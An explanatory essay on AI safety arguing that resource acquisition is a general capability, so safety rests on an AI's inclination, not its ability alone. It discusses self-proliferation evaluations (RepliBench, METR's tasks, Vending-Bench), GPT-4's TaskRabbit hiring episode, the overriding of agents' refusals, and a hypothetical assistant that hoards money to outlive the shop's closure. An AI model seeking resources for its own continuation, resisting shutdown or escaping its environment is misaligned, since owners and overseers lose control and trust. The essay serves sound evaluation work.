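# General intelligence, resource acquisition and dangerous capability: ability versus inclination in AI

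## The argument in outline

Research on AI safety distinguishes what a system can do from what it is inclined to do. The distinction matters most for general-purpose systems, because much of what makes them useful to ordinary people would also make them useful to a criminal. This overlap is nearly complete for resource acquisition, which means getting money, computing power, accounts, information or people's help.

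Suppose the owner of a small online shop that sells bicycle lamps asks an AI assistant to run it. The owner provides some starting money, a bank card, an email account and one instruction, to keep the shop going and make it profitable. The instruction does not mention resources, but the assistant cannot carry it out without them. It must earn money, because the supplier wants payment before sending the next batch of lamps. It must rent a server for the website, and probably a larger one in December. When the shop needs photographs of a new lamp, the assistant must hire a contractor, agree a fee and make sure the work gets done. A fraudster running a fake shop that takes payment for lamps and never sends them would also need an income, a server and hired help, and would get them in much the same way.

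### The terms

Ability is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried. Papers on testing AI models call this "capability". *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts philosophical accounts of human ability to AI models, and the definition here follows its wording. Under this definition, an assistant that refuses every request to write a false advertisement may still be able to write one.

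Inclination, called "propensity" in the testing literature, is what a system tends to do when it has both the ability and the opportunity. The shop assistant's arithmetic is an ability, but if it could overcharge customers unnoticed and over many months does not, that is evidence about its inclinations.

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how things and people behave, and the ability to draw ordinary practical conclusions from it. For example, customers leave slow websites, and unpaid contractors stop answering emails. General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and it comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. AGI is a stronger notion than general intelligence,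 and the argument below does not depend on it.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to extreme harm if someone misuses the system or if the system is misaligned. A person misuses a system by using its abilities for a harmful purpose, as a fraudster might when giving orders to an AI assistant. A system is misaligned if it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users do not want. An assistant that raised a shop's income by inventing customer reviews, against the owner's wishes, would be misaligned in a small way.

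Definitions of misalignment vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy statement from Google DeepMind, sorts risks partly by which actor has the bad intent. It counts a case as misalignment only if the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. If the system causes harm without realising it, the paper calls this a mistake. The assistant that sells a faulty batch of lamps because it misread a safety notice has made a mistake, which better ability would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They define alignment as a propensity too, so by their definitions an aligned and a misaligned system could have exactly the same capabilities.

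### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. A system with common sense can work out what a task needs and how to get it.
2. So many tasks need money, computing power and other people's help that a generally capable system will be able to get them.
3. The same ability serves harmful ends as well as harmless ones.
4. Developers cannot remove this ability without losing much of the system's general ability.

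Anyone who wants to tell a safe system from a dangerous one therefore has to examine inclination, not just ability.

Premise 1 concerns the step from an instruction to a plan. The instruction "make it pay" mentions neither servers nor photographers, but the assistant infers the need for them because it knows roughly how shops work. A system that had to be told each of these needs would not be much use as a manager.

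Premise 2 generalises from the shop. The LessWrong post *instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence* argues for it informally. If every goal called for its own method, no method would be generally useful, and general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. General intelligence is possible because different real-world problems contain the same subtasks. Gathering resources is a step in a great many plans, so almost any highly capable system will be good at it. The post offers no measurements, and its argument does not establish how well existing systems earn money or rent servers. It also moves quickly from the claim that a system is good at getting resources to the claim that it pursues them, whereas premise 2 claims only the ability.

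The third premise is the easiest to accept, provided it is applied only to the skills that harmful and harmless projects share. These include most of the skills needed to acquire resources. Renting a server, for example, takes the same skill whatever the server will host. But some harms require much more than resources. Building a biological weapon requires specialised knowledge that running a lamp shop does not, and a developer might be able to withhold that knowledge from an AI without making it much worse at running the shop.

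The argument depends most on premise 4. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability from a model entirely would be ideal, but that it has so far proved technically elusive and may impair beneficial uses too much for developers to adopt it. This is the judgement of one laboratory's researchers about dangerous capabilities in general, and the claim about beneficial uses is tentative. Resource acquisition looks like a harder case than most, since an assistant that cannot bring in money cannot run the shop. *instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence* makes the same observation about earning money, and one reader replied that AGI is "dangerous for exactly the same reason why it is useful". That reply summarises premise 4 but does not prove it. Whether developers can remove one skill without damaging related ones is an empirical question, and the answer could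 differ from one skill to another.

The conclusion is more modest than it may sound, because a system that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its inclinations. Shah and colleagues therefore allow a developer to argue that a model is safe because tests show it lacks the capability to cause the harm, so nobody needs to guard against that capability's use. This argument stops working as systems improve. If premise 4 were false, developers could keep using it indefinitely by removing each dangerous skill as it appeared, and inclination would matter much less.

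The risk also depends on where an AI system is deployed, as well as on its ability and inclination. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. They state that capabilities alone would not be sufficient. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as opening accounts or making payments. A shop owner who puts a £200 limit on an AI assistant's bank card reduces what can go wrong without changing the assistant's ability or inclination. The drawback is that the limit also restricts how much stock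 the assistant can buy.

### How evaluators divided the question

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases a plan for testing AI models on the same distinction. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research institutes. They defined extreme risks by the scale of harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption to the social and political order. They proposed that developers use "dangerous capability evaluations" to find out how capable a model is of causing such harm, and "alignment evaluations" to find out how strong its propensity to cause it is.

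Shevlane and colleagues combine the two kinds of test in a rule of thumb. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused, misaligned or both. Capability testing therefore measures whether the model could cause extreme harm if it or its user intended to. A developer who wants to release a highly dangerous model needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

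Their table lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation includes breaking out of the computer environment in which the model runs and finding ways to copy its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) elsewhere. It also includes generating revenue independently, for example through crowdwork (small paid jobs done online) or ransomware attacks, using that revenue to acquire cloud computing, and operating many other AI systems. Apart from the break-out and the ransomware, the shop assistant does a good part of this for its owner every week.

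Other entries also describe skills that are useful in running the shop. Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them sensibly when something unexpected happens, as the owner would want if the supplier went bankrupt in November. Persuasion covers convincing people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical things, and selling lamps takes a milder form of it.

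Shevlane and colleagues say they left many generically useful capabilities out of the table, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, even though these could be relevant to exerting influence or evading oversight. The choice is sensible, since a list that included understanding text would have flagged every language model. But in making it, they also concede part of the argument. They give no test for when a useful skill stops being generic, and the list includes paying for cloud computing with money the system has earned but not reading the provider's prices. The table records expert judgement about which abilities deserve watching, rather than identifying a separable group of abilities that only a dangerous system would have.

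Two further remarks in the paper support this argument. Shevlane and colleagues note that a model need not have every relevant capability itself, because a user can supply some of them and the model can get others from hired workers or other AI systems. The ability to hire people can therefore make up for skills that a system lacks, and a test that finds one of those skills missing proves less than it appears to. Shevlane and colleagues also expect that results on dangerous capabilities will often correlate with a model's overall capabilities. They raise this as a commercial worry, since a developer who publishes such results may reveal to competitors how good its next product is. They do not measure the correlation, but premises 2 and 4 would lead one to predict it.

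The paper lists behaviours for evaluators to look for when assessing a model's propensities. They include pursuing long-term goals other than those the developer or user supplied, seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems against human interests. The list also includes a desirable behaviour, resisting malicious users who try to access the model's dangerous capabilities.

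Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the most challenging part of the programme. A capability test can succeed by finding one way to bring the ability out, but assurance about inclination has to hold across a wide range of settings, most of which the evaluators will never see. In their example, an AI agent asserts that it does not object to being shut down, which is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to preserve itself. Similarly, the shop owner learns little by asking the assistant whether it would ever overcharge a customer. If the argument is right, evaluators have to move from measuring ability, which they have some idea how to do, to measuring inclination, which they find much harder.

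### Two difficulties for the distinction

The user may supply the harmful aim. If a fraudster owns an assistant that has no bad inclinations and faithfully does what its owner asks, the assistant will run a fake shop as competently as a real one unless its training or permissions stop it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even an aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Shevlane and colleagues partly allow for this problem by counting resistance to malicious users as part of alignment, so that good inclination means more than obedience.

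The other difficulty is that competence may itself produce inclinations. The distinction between ability and inclination is most useful if a developer can raise one without changing the other. Instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, casts doubt on this. There is a hint of the problem in the testing programme too. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluators to examine how goal-directed a system is, which they treat as partly a question of capability, since a system has to be able to pursue goals effectively, and partly a question of alignment.

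## Why common sense includes getting what a task needs

Researchers were thinking about how a computer could turn an instruction into a plan long before any computer could do it. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), a paper for a December 1958 conference at Teddington, England. People would give the program facts and goals as sentences in a formal language, and it would deduce further sentences from them. When it deduced an imperative, it would carry out the action. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows.

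### From the desk to the airport

McCarthy illustrated the idea with what Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues, in *Getting to the Airport*, call the oldest planning problem in AI. He is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too. The program knows where these things are, and that home and the airport lie in the same county. It also has some general rules, for instance that a person can walk between two places at home, and that a person who is at the car can drive it between two places in the county. In words, the deduction runs like this:

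1. McCarthy is at his desk, and the desk and the car are both at home, so he can walk to the car.
2. If he walks to the car, he will be at the car.
3. Once he is at the car he can drive to the airport, because home and the airport are in the same county.
4. If he drives to the airport, he will be there.
5. Walking to the car and then driving will therefore take him from the desk to the airport.
6. He wants to be at the airport, so he should start by walking to the car.

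The goal does not mention a car, but the program deduces that the car is a means to the goal, and its first instruction is to go and get it. McCarthy also left out any explicit premise that one can drive from his home to the airport. He explained that people do not memorise a separate fact for every pair of places, so giving the machine such facts would be cheating.

This is a very small example of premise 1. It is easy partly because McCarthy already owns the car, but the method does not depend on that. If someone added the rules that a person with money can hire a taxi and that a person who sells something has money, chaining the steps as before would give a traveller without a car a plan that begins with selling something.

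In the *Discussion of the Paper* published with McCarthy's paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel recommended it to a proposed Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He argued that its conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the traveller might cancel the flight, and the program took no account of the time. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in its memory would have no way to pick out the few that mattered. McCarthy replied that he had chosen the example to study a kind of reasoning, not to solve a practical problem. He accepted that practical problems would need a much more complex model, but thought the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties.

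Bar-Hillel was right about the difficulty. McCarthy later wrote, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, that programs with impressive expertise in one field were "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond their original scope, because they lacked common sense. But Bar-Hillel's objections do not count against premise 1. Taking a taxi means paying for someone else's help, and comparing its price with the cost of driving is part of deciding how to use resources. A program that met his objections would have needed more knowledge about how to get what a task requires than McCarthy's had.

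The same is true when plans go wrong. In *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (2001), McCarthy considers a traveller who plans to fly from Glasgow to Moscow and then loses his ticket. A planning program that takes the loss into account can no longer show that the original plan works. The obvious fix is to get another ticket, which takes money or a helpful airline. A program that could not find this fix would be of little use to the traveller.

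Knowing how people obtain a resource is different from being able to obtain it. The assistant running the lamp shop may be able to explain how a small business gets a bank loan but fail to get one, perhaps because it loses track of the application in the third week or sends the bank two forecasts that disagree. It might also fail because the bank requires a director's passport, but that is a lack of access rather than ability, and the owner could fix it in an afternoon. McCarthy's example supports premise 1, which concerns working out what is needed. Premise 2, that a generally capable system will succeed in getting it, needs a separate argument.

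### Why general ability might include this one

*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, argues for premise 2. It starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which, roughly, no algorithm does better than any other on average across all conceivable tasks.

To explain this, tailcalled uses an arithmetic test with two questions, 2 + 2 and 3 × 2. If each correct answer earns a point, a program that answers 4 and 6 scores two. But another conceivable test deducts a point for each correct answer, and on that test the same program scores minus two, so its average over the two tests is zero. If wrong answers score zero on both tests, a program that answers 5 and 7 also averages zero.

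One no free lunch theorem concerns learning from examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases, 50%, across all possible yes-or-no problems. Suppose a program has studied the shop's past orders and must predict whether customers will return two new ones. There are four possibilities: customers return both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A program that predicts no returns gets zero, one, one and two predictions right, which is four out of eight. Every other pair of predictions also gets four out of eight. The past orders don't help, because the theorem gives all four possibilities equal weight whatever happened before.

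In real tasks, people need correct arithmetic far more often than incorrect arithmetic, and a shopkeeper can learn something about future returns from past ones. This is why tailcalled traces general intelligence to subtasks that many tasks share, such as arithmetic and obtaining resources.

Logan Zoellner, commenting on tailcalled's post, disagreed and argued that generality comes from simplicity. In Zoellner's view, our universe has simple regularities, so a system that prefers simple explanations will do well in it. Zoellner gave the example of a program on an idealised computer that must both factor large integers and win at the board game Go. The two tasks share no subgoals and involve no resources to acquire, but a preference for simplicity would still help with both.

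In reply, tailcalled argued that a world without regularities is more or less the same as a world without common tasks. Different games of Go share a starting position and recurring patterns, so one program can play them all. Factoring has none of these, and programmers use quite different methods for it. A lot of computing power is the one thing both tasks clearly need.

The evidence on learning supports Zoellner. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random data is incompressible. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500,000 when k is 20. But real datasets compress well. The researchers also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for.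 They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks still learned patterns that carried over to new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure.

But premise 2 can hold even if Zoellner is right. It only requires that many real tasks need resources, not that this explains why general intelligence exists. Zoellner's example avoids the need for resources by leaving out the real world. The weak point in tailcalled's argument is that the no-free-lunch theorems help explain why a general algorithm needs some shared structure to work with, but don't imply that this structure includes money. tailcalled also counts multiplying large matrices as a common subtask, and a system could be excellent at that without being able to sell a lamp. The claim about resources rests instead on ordinary observation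 of what plans need.

A system may also lack a skill that it often needs. tailcalled acknowledges that "acquire resources" is not a single basic action and that it takes a lot of supporting thought. In the shop, it includes setting prices, dealing with suppliers, keeping accounts and noticing when a contractor is about to let you down. A system could do nearly all of these well and still go bankrupt because it did one badly. General competence makes a system likely to succeed at getting resources, but we would need to test it to find out how likely.

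### Whether useful and harmful ability are the same

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, makes the much stronger claim that useful ability and malign ability are in some sense the same thing in a truly general system. On this view, a developer could not build a system that can engineer nanotechnology but cannot deceive or plot, just as they could not build one that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

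To invent a new field of mathematics, a system has to understand objects that behave unlike any it has met before, and then make plans with them. Ruthenis thinks any system that can do this also has the basic machinery for inventing deception, so if a developer deleted its existing skill at deception, it could work out a replacement. A system without that machinery would be of little use because it could not produce new ideas.

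In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) calls this machinery of general intelligence a "meta-capability", meaning that it makes other capabilities easier to acquire. But being able to acquire a skill is different from having it. Most people could learn to pick locks, but most would fail if they tried today. If ability means what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, then engineering and deception are separate abilities, even if both come from general intelligence. Ruthenis partly allows for this by distinguishing the general machinery from the detailed knowledge that practical work needs.

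Ruthenis also assumes that a system either has the machinery of general intelligence or lacks it. If general intelligence comes in degrees, a developer might find a useful system that is good at engineering and poor at plotting. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis concedes that views of this kind are almost purely theoretical, while the case against them draws on studies of real systems, but replies that the two sides are talking about different subjects. If so, the studies cannot support Ruthenis's view either.

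The argument about resource acquisition does not need such a strong claim. Renting a server for a fake shop takes the same knowledge as renting one for a real shop, so the comparison with red and blue cars is a good one here. It is a poor one for nanotechnology and deception, which call for different knowledge.

Klotz goes further and argues that general intelligence is itself dangerous, even in a well-aligned AGI. If that were right, good inclinations would offer much less protection. Klotz's evidence is that horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face threats to their survival that they created themselves. This is very little evidence, because humans are the only species in the comparison with general intelligence of this kind, and they have not died out.

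### Three meanings of "self-directed"

People who worry about AI systems acquiring resources often imagine systems that do it on their own. "On their own" can mean three things, and the shop needs only some of them.

- The system acquires resources because someone told it to. The owner writes "rent a bigger server for December", and the assistant rents one.
- The system chooses to acquire resources as a means to a task that someone assigned. The owner asks it to keep the shop going, and the assistant sees that December will be busy and rents the server.
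- The system acquires resources for an end of its own. The assistant puts aside part of each month's takings so that it can keep itself running after the owner closes the shop.

An assistant that only follows explicit instructions about resources is useful in the way a good bookkeeping program is. But the owner has to notice every need, and on a busy day in December may notice too late. An assistant that chooses its own means saves the owner this work, which is the reason for having a manager. AI researchers have long wanted such an assistant. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out to design a program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its "assigned goal".

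An assistant doesn't need goals of its own to do its owner's tasks. So when tailcalled writes that we want AI systems to seek power, and gives earning money as an example, this is true only if it means choosing ways to do the owner's task, not pursuing goals of their own. The confusion comes partly from the phrase "power-seeking", which people use both for earning a living and for breaking into a data centre. Several commenters on the post disliked the phrase for this reason, and one suggested "optionality-seeking" instead.

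A receipt for a second server does not show whether the assistant rented it for the shop's Christmas rush or for itself. The difference should appear when the task ends. If the owner closes the shop, an assistant that wanted the server only for the shop has no reason to keep it. We cannot tell from usefulness alone whether competent systems tend to develop goals of their own.

### How much is enough

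An AI can also go wrong in choosing how to carry out an assigned task, because more resources nearly always make success a little more likely. Erik Jenner raised this problem in another comment on tailcalled's post. A system that has to build advanced nanotechnology needs laboratories and computing power. But the plan most likely to succeed might also include killing everyone so that nobody could interfere, or turning the whole planet into computers, which the people who set the task do not want. Jenner argued that people can want some power-seeking without wanting an unlimited amount, and he suggested that researchers work on limiting it as well as directing it.

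tailcalled partly agreed, but thought that "limiting power-seeking" was a poor way to look for a solution, because it describes the goal as less of something that people often want. It would be better to work out which kinds of power-seeking to limit. tailcalled also pointed out that a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down, need not be poor. It could build up a great deal of infrastructure and simply not use it against them.

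The shop example seems to support Jenner's argument. The first server is essential and the second is sensible in December. A tenth would make a crash only very slightly less likely, and the owner would not want to pay for it. More resources therefore stop adding much usefulness well before the assistant has everything that might help. An owner can set a spending limit near that point and check that the assistant keeps to it. If the assistant instead had plentiful resources and only a promise to behave, the owner would have to trust it. The limit will sometimes be too low, and the shop will then lose sales.

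The amount of resources also matters for premise 2, because getting some is much easier than getting a great many. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) offer a way to describe this difference in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*. They argue that discussions of powerful AI conflate three quantities: capability, generality and control. To measure the first two, they arrange tasks by difficulty and plot how often a system succeeds at each level. Capability is the area under the resulting curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls.

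Two hypothetical shop assistants face tasks rated from 0 to 10 in difficulty. One succeeds at every task up to difficulty 3 and at nothing harder. The other's success rate falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 6. If success rate is plotted against difficulty, the area under both curves is 3, so the assistants are equally capable by this measure. The first is more general because it can do all the easy tasks. It always manages to rent a server but never gets a bank loan, which is harder. The second sometimes fails to rent the server but occasionally gets the loan. This idea of generality is narrower than competence across many kinds of task, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo say it does not capture performance in very different areas.

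They define control as how reliable and deliberate a system's actions are, and measure it by how little the system's path varies. In their example, an agent on a simple grid has to reach a goal without falling into a pit. They argue that an agent with more control is safer there because it wanders less. They add that whether control makes a system safer depends on its goals, since a system can also do harm deliberately and reliably. The three quantities are not fully independent. As a system gains control over its surroundings, new actions become available to it, and these can make it more capable. Money works in much the same way, since an assistant with £5,000 can hire people it couldn't hire with £50.

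Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for modest sums. Suppose the shop makes a profit of £2,000 a month, enough to pay for a server and a photographer. A system with broad everyday competence might well manage that. But it is far less than the resources behind extreme harms, which Shevlane and colleagues measured in hundreds of billions of dollars. The shop could not reach that scale just by selling more lamps, because the number of cyclists is limited, and it would attract the attention of banks, tax inspectors and larger competitors long before then.

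An AI system has one advantage over a human shopkeeper in that someone can run many copies of it. A thousand copies, each making £2,000 a month, would bring in £2 million a month. But they would need a thousand markets that were not already full. If they all sold bicycle lamps, they would mostly take customers from each other.

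## What acquiring resources takes, and how well systems do it

Getting resources for the lamp shop takes at least nine steps, from finding something people will buy to recovering when things go wrong. Each step has an everyday form that takes ordinary competence and a harder form that takes specialised knowledge. Each also has a dishonest form, which often needs only a willingness to break a rule.

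| Step | Ordinary competence | Specialised knowledge | Only willingness to break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an opportunity | Noticing that customers keep asking for a brighter lamp | Judging the demand for a medical device | Selling lamps that failed a safety test |
| Planning | Ordering stock before December | Scheduling a factory's production | Leaving out a step that the law requires |
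| Opening accounts | Filling in forms for an owner whom the bank can identify | Getting a licence for a regulated business | Lying on the form |
| Producing something of value | Writing clear product descriptions | Designing the lamp's circuit | Selling someone else's work as one's own |
| Negotiating | Asking the supplier for a discount | Drafting a long supply contract | Inventing a cheaper quote from a rival |
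| Being paid | Sending an invoice | Handling sales tax in several countries | Taking payment for lamps and never sending them |
| Budgeting | Keeping back enough for the next batch | Insuring against currency movements | Refusing refunds that are due |
| Renting computing power | Renting a server for the website | Running a large AI model across several machines | Paying with someone else's card |
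| Recovering from setbacks | Finding another supplier | Tracing a fault in the website's code | Hiding a faulty batch from customers |

Dishonest business takes hardly any more ability than honest business. A shopkeeper who can quote a real offer from a rival supplier can also make one up. A test of honest business therefore measures most of the ability that a small fraud requires, as expected from premise 3. Other crimes, such as breaking into a company's computers, take specialised knowledge as well as willingness.

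Opening accounts is unusual because the main obstacle is access rather than skill. The assistant can fill in the form, but the owner has to be the customer.

### The first tests, in 2023

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found the model ineffective at these tasks. The finding was preliminary. ARC had early versions of GPT-4, not the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose).

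The tests became known for an episode in which GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past an obstacle online. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could deal with a hired worker, but not that it could think of hiring one on its own.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller results from ARC's evaluation team, which had by then become a separate organisation called METR. The paper examines "autonomous replication and adaptation", defined as a system's ability, without help, to make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change approach when a strategy fails.

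The researchers built four agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act. Three used versions of GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted twelve tasks, for 48 runs in total. The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted anything the agent sent.

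All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a small language model on a rented server. Across the 48 runs, the agents completed the task in nine and partly completed it in three more.

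Many of the failures had little to do with a lack of specialised knowledge. One agent had to find how many valid votes Austrians cast in the 2022 presidential election. It didn't scroll far enough down the page, and decided to wait until the results were out. Another researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student it was meant to research. A third, whose job was to make sure that its own controlling program always restarted, ran a command that would have shut the program down if both had been on the same machine. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not get past difficulties.

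Kinniment and colleagues measured ability separately from inclination. Both companies had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often did. In one run of the email task, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. A human overseer overwrote each refusal and let the agent continue. The researchers also told the simplest agent that its ultimate goal was to gain and keep control of as many resources as possible. Its attempts are therefore no evidence that it would have sought resources unprompted, though its failures are evidence of limits on its ability.

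None of the twelve tasks required an agent to earn money, and in most of them the researchers provided whatever accounts the agent needed. They wanted tasks easier than full replication, so that they could safely conclude that a system which failed most of them was incapable of it. This works well for weak systems, but a system that passed all twelve would need a harder test.

### Component skills of self-replication

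OpenAI's newer model still scored low a year later. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on this successor to GPT-4, describes tasks such as loading a language model onto a cloud computing account that the testers provided. GPT-4o completed some parts of the replication tasks but never completed a whole one in 100 trials.

A score of zero is hard to learn from, because a system that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that never starts. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 evaluations. Some involve acquiring resources directly, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. Others test later steps, such as copying a model onto a new machine and keeping it running there.

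The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks success rates over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. The five highest-scoring models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. The latest figures in the trend are about a year old.

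The pattern fits the division between ordinary and specialised skill. Buying computing power mostly means choosing a product and paying for it, whereas getting a large model to run on unfamiliar hardware takes engineering. The 60% covers both kinds of task, so it does not measure resource acquisition alone. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and that a real system would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing.

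Plans with several steps are hard to complete because every step has to succeed. Suppose a plan has five independent steps and a system succeeds at each one 60% of the time. It completes the plan with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance of success at each step rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The ability to recover from a setback can therefore matter more than a moderate improvement in any one skill. But a second attempt helps only if it differs from the first, and for one of the agents in the 2023 tests, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Some setbacks also rule out a second attempt, such as a bank closing the account.

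### A year with a vending machine

The test closest to running the lamp shop comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses. Backlund and Petersson described the first version in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent ran a simulated vending machine. Each task was very simple, but the work went on for a long time. They were measuring long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a task sensibly over a long period, and found that performance often deteriorated as a run went on. They also noted that the abilities to acquire capital and manage resources have both good and bad uses.

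In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and tries to have as much money as possible after one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, emails them, orders goods, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is out of business. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close down and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

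The newest scores date from September 2026. Some come from the benchmark's leaderboard and others from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each is an average of five or six runs. The first seven models in the table have the highest scores, and the eighth is there for comparison.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | about 31 times |
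| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | about 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about 22 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | about 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | about 21 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | about 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | about 11 times |

The best system turned $500 into $15,515, which is a large return, but the business could earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. The estimate is for a good strategy, so it doesn't show what a typical shopkeeper would earn.

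A simulated year costs about $810 in usage fees for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the profits were real, Astra's would cover its fees about 18 times over and Sol's more than 130 times. Shevlane and colleagues' account of self-proliferation includes a model earning money and spending it on computing power. In the simulation, at least, the fees for running the best models are now small compared with what those models make.

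Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents have machines at the same location. When GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 competed, they finished with averages of $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930 respectively. Their combined total was about 78% of what the three made when each had the location to itself. A thousand copies of the lamp-shop assistant would reduce one another's earnings in the same way, on a larger scale.

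### General ability or specific training

If resource acquisition is part of general intelligence, systems that are better in general should also be better at making money. This is roughly what happened over several years. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025, while RepliBench scores were also climbing. The two increases may still have different causes.

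Comparing models from the same month is more informative, and the link looks weaker there. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on its indexes of general ability and coding agents. Yet Astra made nearly three times as much money as Fable 5.1 on Vending-Bench 2, a gap far too big to be explained by a few lucky runs. Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5, but that difference might be luck, since the leaderboard gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5.

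The steady rise in the record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Andon Labs draws its trend line only through models that were the best at the time of their release. Such a line can only go up, since it leaves out models that did worse than their predecessors.

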